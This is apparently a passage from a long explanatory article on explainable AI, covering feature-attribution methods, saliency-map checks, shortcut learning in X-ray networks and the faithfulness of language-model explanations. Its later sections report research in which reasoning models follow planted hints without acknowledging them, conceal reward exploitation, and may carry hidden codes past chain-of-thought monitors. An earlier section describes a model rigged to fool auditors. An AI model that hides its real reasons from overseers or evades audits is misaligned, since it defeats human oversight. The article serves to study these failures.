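Anchors, a later method related to LIME, returns an IF-THEN rule that is meant to be sufficient for the prediction. Siala and colleagues reran the method's original experiments, with three datasets and four types of model, and looked for pairs of rules that had opposite conclusions but could apply to the same person. They found such pairs in all twelve combinations of dataset and model, making up between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs with opposite conclusions. One customer's explanation could therefore imply the opposite of the decision another customer received.

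Finding a counterfactual for an ensemble also takes a search, because there is no simple equation to solve. A program repeatedly alters the refused application, runs the model on each version and returns the approved version with the smallest change. Someone must again choose how to measure the size of a change. Under the lender's logistic regression, the applicant could owe about 1,855 less or earn about 5,480 more, and comparing the two requires a judgement about which is easier. The program might also return a version without the missed payment, which the applicant can no longer change.

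Still, one run of the model can confirm a counterfactual, but not a SHAP or LIME score. Lenders must often give reasons to applicants they refuse, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that counterfactuals may suit ordinary consumers better than a technical explanation.

### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

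The researchers then ran six methods on models trained on four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. One dataset held seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset with 20 facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants. Compared with the neural network, logistic regression led to similar or less disagreement.

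Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. The logistic regression at the start of this section has weights of 4 and 0.8, contributions of 1.6 and 0.8, and contributions relative to the average applicant of 0.60 and 0.64. All three pairs are correct, but the last reverses the ranking. LIME estimates something like the weights, while SHAP estimates something like the last pair. The gradient methods in the experiment differed in a similar way. Two that measure slopes agreed closely with each other, as did two that multiply slopes by the size of the input, but the two groups disagreed strongly.

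Users don't seem to know which question each method answers. In a follow-up study, about 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. A lender with conflicting explanations could likewise pick whichever one looked best in a letter.

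*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that its explainers agree more. That would spare users some confusion, but two explainers can agree and both be wrong. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation checks. That is probably their most defensible use, since a developer who sees a suspicious SHAP score can test the model directly, which a refused applicant usually can't do.

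### Models built to fool the explainers

LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial applications, which often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) shows how a dishonest developer could exploit this. The developer trains one model that discriminates and another that looks fair, and adds a detector that distinguishes real applications from artificial ones. The detector sends real applications to the discriminatory model. When an auditor runs LIME or SHAP, it sends most of the artificial applications to the fair-looking model, so the explanation shows no sign of discrimination.

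*SHLIME* (2025) looks for ways to foil the same attack. An auditor can also get around it without an explainer, by comparing the decisions that real applicants from different groups received. The rigged model makes the same decisions on real applications as the discriminatory one, so its decisions show the same pattern. But the auditor needs to have those decisions and know which group each applicant belongs to.

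### Can a Shapley score point to the wrong input?

Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead, so estimating the scores better may not be enough. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which a model has two yes-or-no inputs, here called A and B.

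| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

When A and B are both "yes", the output is 1, as it is whenever A is "yes". The average of the four outputs is 0.75. If the method reveals A first, the average rises by 0.25 to 1. If it reveals B first, the average rises to 1.25, and revealing A then lowers it by 0.25 to 1. A's gain and loss cancel, so A scores zero. B scores 0.25, although changing B would not have changed the output.

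*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) tested Shapley values on all 65,534 functions that turn four yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output that isn't always the same. It calls an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. In 62% of the functions, Shapley values ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one for at least one combination of input values. Across all functions and combinations, about a million cases, this happened roughly 10% of the time, and an irrelevant input ranked first in about one case in 630. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

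These counts treat every function and every input as equally likely, but a credit model is not a function picked at random. The counts therefore prove that the fault exists without showing how often it would affect a lender. Marques-Silva and Huang also report little to no correlation between exact Shapley values and the output of the SHAP tool.

One reply is that Shapley scores and relevance measure different things, so a mismatch is not a problem. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), which argues the critics' case, answers that earlier researchers had claimed more for the scores. They had justified them partly by saying that an input with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero.

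Whether the critics are right depends on what "no influence" means. In the table, B has no influence on this decision, but it affects the output when A is "no", and the Shapley formula includes those cases too. An input that never affects the output scores zero if the inputs vary independently. So the defenders can fairly say that the score measures how far an input moved the estimate from the average. But an applicant who receives a list of "main reasons" will surely read it as a list of what the decision in their case depended on, and on that reading the critics are right.

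The critics want to keep Shapley values. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, attribute the problem to using the average output as v, and propose replacing it with a function based on logical guarantees. In the simplest scheme, a set of inputs is worth 1 if fixing them guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the table, A then gets the full score of 1 and B gets 0, as they should. The 2026 paper reviews practical methods for computing such corrected scores.

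The logistic regression would have approved the applicant's loan if either the missed payment or the debt had been absent, with the other unchanged. Neither fact guarantees the refusal alone, but together they do, so each scores one half. This answers the applicant's question about the decision better than comparing 1.6 with 0.8 does. It works less well for the 35% estimate, because almost any change in debt would move that figure a little. The lender would first have to decide how large a change counts as a different answer, and that choice could affect the scores.

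## What do explanations of deep neural networks show?

In the loan example, every explanation could refer to named inputs such as debt or a missed payment. A network that reads X-rays takes in pixels, which have no fixed meaning. The same pixel may show a rib in one scan and the heart in the next. To detect anything, such as the cloudy patch of a pneumonia, the network has to combine pixels in its unlabelled middle layers.

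A single feature can also be spread over several units. Suppose two middle units of the loan network compute the sum and the difference of a debt signal and a missed-payment signal. For an applicant with signals of 3 and 1, their logged values are 4 and 2. The next layer adds half of each, which gives 3, the original debt signal. The network therefore uses only the debt signal here, although each middle unit responds to both signals.

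With two units, you could work this out by algebra. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used a network with 6,963,081 learned numbers. They said the available methods for finding which features drove its predictions were inexact, and gave heat maps as an example.

### Heat maps from gradients

A heat map, or saliency map, colours each part of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to the output. The simplest kind uses gradients, which here measure how much the output changes when a pixel is made very slightly brighter. Training already relies on gradients for the weights, so computing them for the pixels takes little computation.

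The gradient can miss an input that mattered a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, which for images is often all black. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from one to the other:

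$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2, and 0 on the second half. The score is (2 − 0) × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, which is called completeness.

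The choice of baseline can hide pixels that the network relies on. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. Air normally looks black on a chest X-ray, so if a network detected a collapsed lung from the dark gap of air beside it, that gap would score at or near zero on the map.

Completeness also does not determine how to divide the credit among the inputs. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

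### Explanations in human concepts

A heat map shows which part of an image mattered to the network, but not which feature of that part. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests whether a concept that a person has chosen, such as stripes, affects the network's output. The person collects images with and without stripes, and a simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity of the units in one layer. This gives a direction in that layer that represents "more stripes". TCAV then measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra".

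A direction can involve many units, so this approach can handle features that are spread across them. In the loan network above, "more debt" is the direction in which both middle units rise together. But TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of and collected examples for.

A long list of candidate concepts makes this less of a problem. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) ranked concepts by their importance to a model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which referred to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Doctors use these on patients they already suspect are ill, so the model was partly relying on a doctor's earlier judgement.

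### Sanity checks

An edge detector is a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. Its output for a photograph of a bird can look much like a saliency map, although it contains no information about any network. This similarity led Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), to test whether popular maps depended on the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps each time, because a map that explains what the network has learned should change when its learned weights are replaced.

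Maps of plain gradients changed as the researchers randomised the network's layers, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave practically the same map throughout. With integrated gradients, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Randomisation scrambled the signs of the scores almost at once, but someone looking at the picture could easily miss that.

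A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

Later work has made these verdicts less clear-cut. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when tested on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because some structure from the input survives the randomisation. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a test on a medical-image network, one kind of map failed the check by one measure, with a similarity of 0.963 after randomisation. It passed by another, because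 the most important tenth of the map overlapped with the original by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

Some current methods still produce similar maps after a network's learned weights are randomised. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested this on a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 images. Randomising the final classifier cut the correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.39. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was 0.75, and it was 0.81 after the next block of layers was also randomised. Yet SmoothGrad had been better at locating the diseased spots on the leaves. A map can therefore highlight the right spot largely because of edges and textures in the image, regardless of what the classifier has learned.

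*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method that passes them could still be useless in practice.

### What the impossibility results prove

People often read a positive score as a sign that raising the input would raise the output. Two functions of one input show why this can fail:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{x}{2} \qquad\qquad g(x) = \min(2x,\; 3 - x)$$

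With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, both functions go from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 2 the first function is rising and the second is falling, so the score can't be used to tell which way the output would move if x increased.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. For any two ways a model might behave near an input, such as rising and falling, there are two models that behave in those ways and receive the same score for that input. A test that uses only the score therefore can't guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and missed cases than random guessing.

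The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The method is complete and also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple bent shapes elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are, but linear models are not, and for linear models the scores are reliable.
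- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

This is a worst-case result, and explanation methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well the methods predicted whether the output was sensitive to an input and which way it would move. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the datasets with named inputs, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests were harsh because they were about single pixels, while a doctor would want to know about a region.

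Despite the theorem, someone can test whether a network is sensitive to a watermark by changing the watermark and running the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten pixels and a network whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases of sensitivity with no false alarms.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a newer theorem, with a machine-checked proof. When inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful to the model, stable across models and complete (covering every pair of inputs). This is because training can produce equally accurate models that rely on different inputs, one mainly on A and another mainly on B. A faithful ranking must put A first for one model and B first for the other, so it cannot be stable unless it leaves A and B unranked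 against each other. A hospital that retrains its network could therefore get different explanations for the same scan, even if the network is just as accurate as before.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Zech and colleagues found a clear case in a network they trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also tested it on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

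| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as it did within each training hospital, but its score of 0.931 on the combined images stood out. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the NIH, so a network can achieve much of that score by recognising the hospital, without detecting disease. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone gives 0.861.

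To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was higher on images from the training hospitals, at 0.899, and lower on those from Indiana, at 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be due to chance.

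The researchers also trained a network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A heat map showed that one of its cues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

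Another network could tell emergency patients from ward patients at Mount Sinai every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

A network can contain information about the hospital without depending on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that removed most of this information from the features of a pathology network. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

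### When a heat map exposes a shortcut and when it doesn't

During the pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays, taking the positive and negative images from different collections. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks and found that they lost half their predictive performance on outside data. Saliency maps often highlighted the left-right markers, which looked different in the two collections.

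The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The estimated odds of COVID-19 rose for the negative image and fell for the positive one, while swapping random patches had much less effect. The swap is stronger evidence than the map because it shows what changed the output. The map was still useful, since the researchers used it to choose what to swap.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at outside hospitals can miss a shortcut. Their networks relied partly on how patients were positioned, and positioning differed between positive and negative images in both collections.

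Other maps look more reassuring than they should. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted medically relevant areas, often the lower lungs. Finer gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. A doctor who saw only the coarse Grad-CAM maps could easily have concluded that the network based its predictions on the lungs.

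Even a perfectly accurate map wouldn't reveal a shortcut that lay in the lungs. Scanner noise covers the whole picture, so a bright patch over the lung on the map looks the same whether the network detected disease there or the noise of a particular machine. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can exploit cues that people can't see.

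Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts so that they knew what the explanations should show. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of the youngest children and trained a network to estimate bone age. The gradient maps highlighted the tag, with a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. But the similarity was still 0.56 for a network that did not use the tag, so the maps would have wrongly suggested that it did. When the shortcut was a blurred background, no method revealed it reliably. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure by which some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

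### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

For the same 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. The median rating for a network that relied on a planted shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3, the midpoint, with any of three kinds of explanation. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 with TCAV explanations and stayed at 3 with the other two kinds.

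Doctors might do better, because they have the medical knowledge to recognise an absurd reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing problems. Without help from AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

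| AI advice | Change without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. The uncertainty range runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

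Explanations don't seem to add much when the advice is good, either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence is still limited.

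Explanations that use human concepts have had mixed results. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that such explanations improved people's accuracy. Letting people correct the concepts the model had detected brought no significant further gain and could lead them to trust the model too much.

Asking users whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for such experiments. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses, sometimes with AI advice and sometimes with a simple explanation too. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

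## Can a language model's answer be explained?

SHAP and LIME explain a score by running a model many times on altered inputs. Delaunay (2026) argues in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* that this suits LLMs badly because every run has to generate a whole text, repeated runs can differ, and the output, such as a letter to an applicant, isn't a number that an input could raise or lower. The methods do work on "decision models", a kind of language model that several companies released in September and October 2026. Such a model might read a patient's notes and return a probability for each of a few fixed options, such as "immediate" or "urgent", but it doesn't write reasons for them. Delaunay could run one on 512 altered versions of a text in about one to three seconds.

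People offer four things as explanations of an ordinary LLM's answers: reasons it writes afterwards, reasoning it writes beforehand, the sources it cites, and researchers' analysis of its internal computation. Any of these can be plausible without being faithful to how the model produced the answer, and each needs its own test.

### Reasons written after the answer

If the lender's LLM replies "refused" and the loan officer then asks why, the model generates its reasons after the decision, so they can't have influenced it. The reasons are faithful only if the factors they name also led to the refusal.

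The lender can test the model's stated reason by changing one factor at a time. In a fictional example, the model refuses the application in 80 of 100 runs. With a debt of 1,200 instead of 12,000, it still refuses 78 times, but without the missed payment it refuses only 15 times. If the stated reason is the debt, it is wrong, however sensible it sounds. A single rerun would prove little, because the answer varies even when the application is unchanged.

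Asking a model directly doesn't establish how it reached its answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models received questions containing hints, and their step-by-step reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. When a follow-up question asked about the hint, the models said they had noticed it 99.4% of the time. These confirmations may be unreliable, because models often agree with whatever a question implies. Even when a model did notice a hint, the hint did not necessarily change its answer.

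### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write it at length. Since each new token depends on the text so far, this reasoning can affect the answer, unlike reasons written afterwards. Many researchers also treat it as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat them this way, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

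Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which such reasoning can be unfaithful.

| What can go wrong | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was already settled, and the reasoning only justifies it | Plant a hint that changes the answer | The reasoning doesn't mention the hint |
| The model needs to write the tokens, but their meaning doesn't match its computation | Cut or corrupt the reasoning | The answer survives changes that should have ruined it |
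| The wording carries information in a hidden code | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning | The model does worse at the task |

For the loan, a tester could change "debt is 40% of income, which is too high" to "debt is 4% of income" and let the model continue. If the model still writes "refused", the refusal did not depend on that sentence, although it seemed to. No single test catches all three problems, and Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading US developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) publishes results for a full set of tests.

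### Planting a hint

Most of the evidence comes from hint experiments. The tester asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should include the hint as a reason for the answer.

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

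In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of planting biases in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a separate experiment, models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

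Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and slightly more explicit hints. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. A second classifier searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to a vote of three other models.

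| Planted hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

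The two columns differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. The keyword search counts any chain of thought that mentions the opinion, while Claude judged whether the answer depended on it. The measured rate at which models admit using a hint therefore depends on the method, even for one set of transcripts. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to clearer hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

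Some of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, said in 2025 that such tests no longer worked because newer models rarely used the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, from a 2026 project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this claim on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It reports that all of them still followed hints, although newer Claude models did so less than older ones. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them.

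All thirty models were also less likely to say they had followed a hint when it was *correct* than when it was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that the models could sometimes get right without a hint. Perhaps models leave out correct hints more often because they can give a sound argument for the right answer instead. If so, their reasoning would look most convincing when it leaves out the hint.

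For the newest closed models, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning, because the developers don't release the original. An ordinary user often reads nothing except the final answer, which reveals less still. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

- In 55.4% of cases, the keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.
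- In 32.4%, they appeared in both.
- In 11.8%, they appeared in neither.
- In 0.5%, they appeared only in the answer.

For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 answers mentioned the hint, although 93% of the chains of thought did. The keyword lists include ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", so some matches probably had nothing to do with the hint. But stray matches alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

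In real use, the influence on a model's answer is rarely a hint in the user's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic case, in which a model picks up a person's preferences from material such as emails or browsing history. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the material reveals the person's politics. The paper measured how often, when an answer followed the preference, the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

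All 15 models recorded this less often when the material came from a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close either gap. Another model tried to detect the tailored answers and reached an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.73. Access to the reasoning raised its AUC by at most 0.02.

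An LLM that looks up an applicant's records before deciding on a loan gets its information through tools and in raw form.

### Do the hint tests measure the right thing?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought can leave something out and still be faithful in what it includes. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed over 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%. In those cases the chain of thought had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

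They also sampled the same question repeatedly. When given a professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests that the single attempts were often just incomplete. Repetition made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or marked with black squares.

This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning fictitious, but it helps a refused applicant much less, because the applicant gets one letter, not sixteen. If that letter omits the deciding factor, it misleads the applicant, even if every factor it mentions played some part.

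Another objection is that the usual hints are too easy. A model can copy "the answer is C" without any written work, so its chain of thought is free to be about something else. When a task is too hard to do without writing, the reasoning has to contain the work. Dhoot, in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, tested this on 11 models in 2026, following an earlier study of Google's Gemini models. The harder hints were in code. For example, a prompt might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing by 4:

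$$(23 + 3) \bmod 4 = 26 \bmod 4 = 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{C}$$

With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint more often than it would have picked that answer by chance, by 3 to 38 percentage points. With coded hints, the difference was at most 5 points. Models that used a coded hint generally wrote out the decoding.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws a similar distinction in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for hard problems, rather than as a full account of its thinking. This is encouraging for anyone monitoring a model for complicated sabotage, but the loan decision takes almost no written work, since the model only has to compare a debt with an income and notice a missed payment. Many routine decisions that organisations automate are probably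 just as easy, and written reasoning is least reliable on easy tasks.

More tasks also become easy as models improve. Dhoot found that Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything down, while most of the other models could not. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information.

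### Citations to sources

Many organisations connect an LLM to a search of their own documents, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. A reader can then check whether a cited passage supports the answer, but this check does not show whether the passage caused the answer, which is what *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) means by "citation faithfulness". For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can give that answer and then cite any retrieved document that agrees.

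Suppose the lender's program retrieves its lending policy, and the LLM refuses our applicant because "debt exceeds 35% of income (paragraph 4)". Paragraph 4 does set that limit, so the citation is correct. But the model might have refused because of the missed payment and then found a paragraph to support the refusal. The difference matters if the lender raises its limit to 45%. A model that relied on the paragraph would approve the applicant, while one that added the citation afterwards might still refuse.

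The lender can check in advance whether the model uses the passage it cites by changing the figure in the retrieved copy and running the model again. Deleting the passage would be a weaker test, because a model that had used it might still give the same answer from its training, which would make a faithful citation look unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents that had received further training with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model it came from, and one was slightly worse. That makes sense, since a reward for the right answer is the same whatever the model cites. (Citations to sources that don't exist are a different fault, which a later section covers.)

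### Tracing the computation

Circuit tracing examines the inside of the model instead of its text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Anthropic published in March 2025.

A unit in an LLM usually responds to many unrelated things, much as each middle unit in the small loan network mixed debt with missed payments. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the parts of the LLM that process information at each token. Training minimises

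$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \text{penalty for active units}$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the output of that part in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation. The penalty keeps most units silent. Only around a hundred are active at any token, and many of them stand for something recognisable, such as Texas. These units are called features, and researchers label each one by reading the texts that activate it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, Anthropic used 30 million features.

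Replacing the original parts with the imitation gives a *replacement model*, which is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original in half the cases in a sample that excluded easy ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms for the copy's errors and reuse the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrections force the copy to match the original exactly on that prompt, so the match doesn't show that the two work in the same way.

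The next step is an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the correction terms and the possible outputs. Each link has a strength:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the target's input, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links. A short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers remove the weak ones, which cuts the nodes to about a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They then group related features by hand.

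*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. Because the graph describes the copy, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the original model also used the Texas step.

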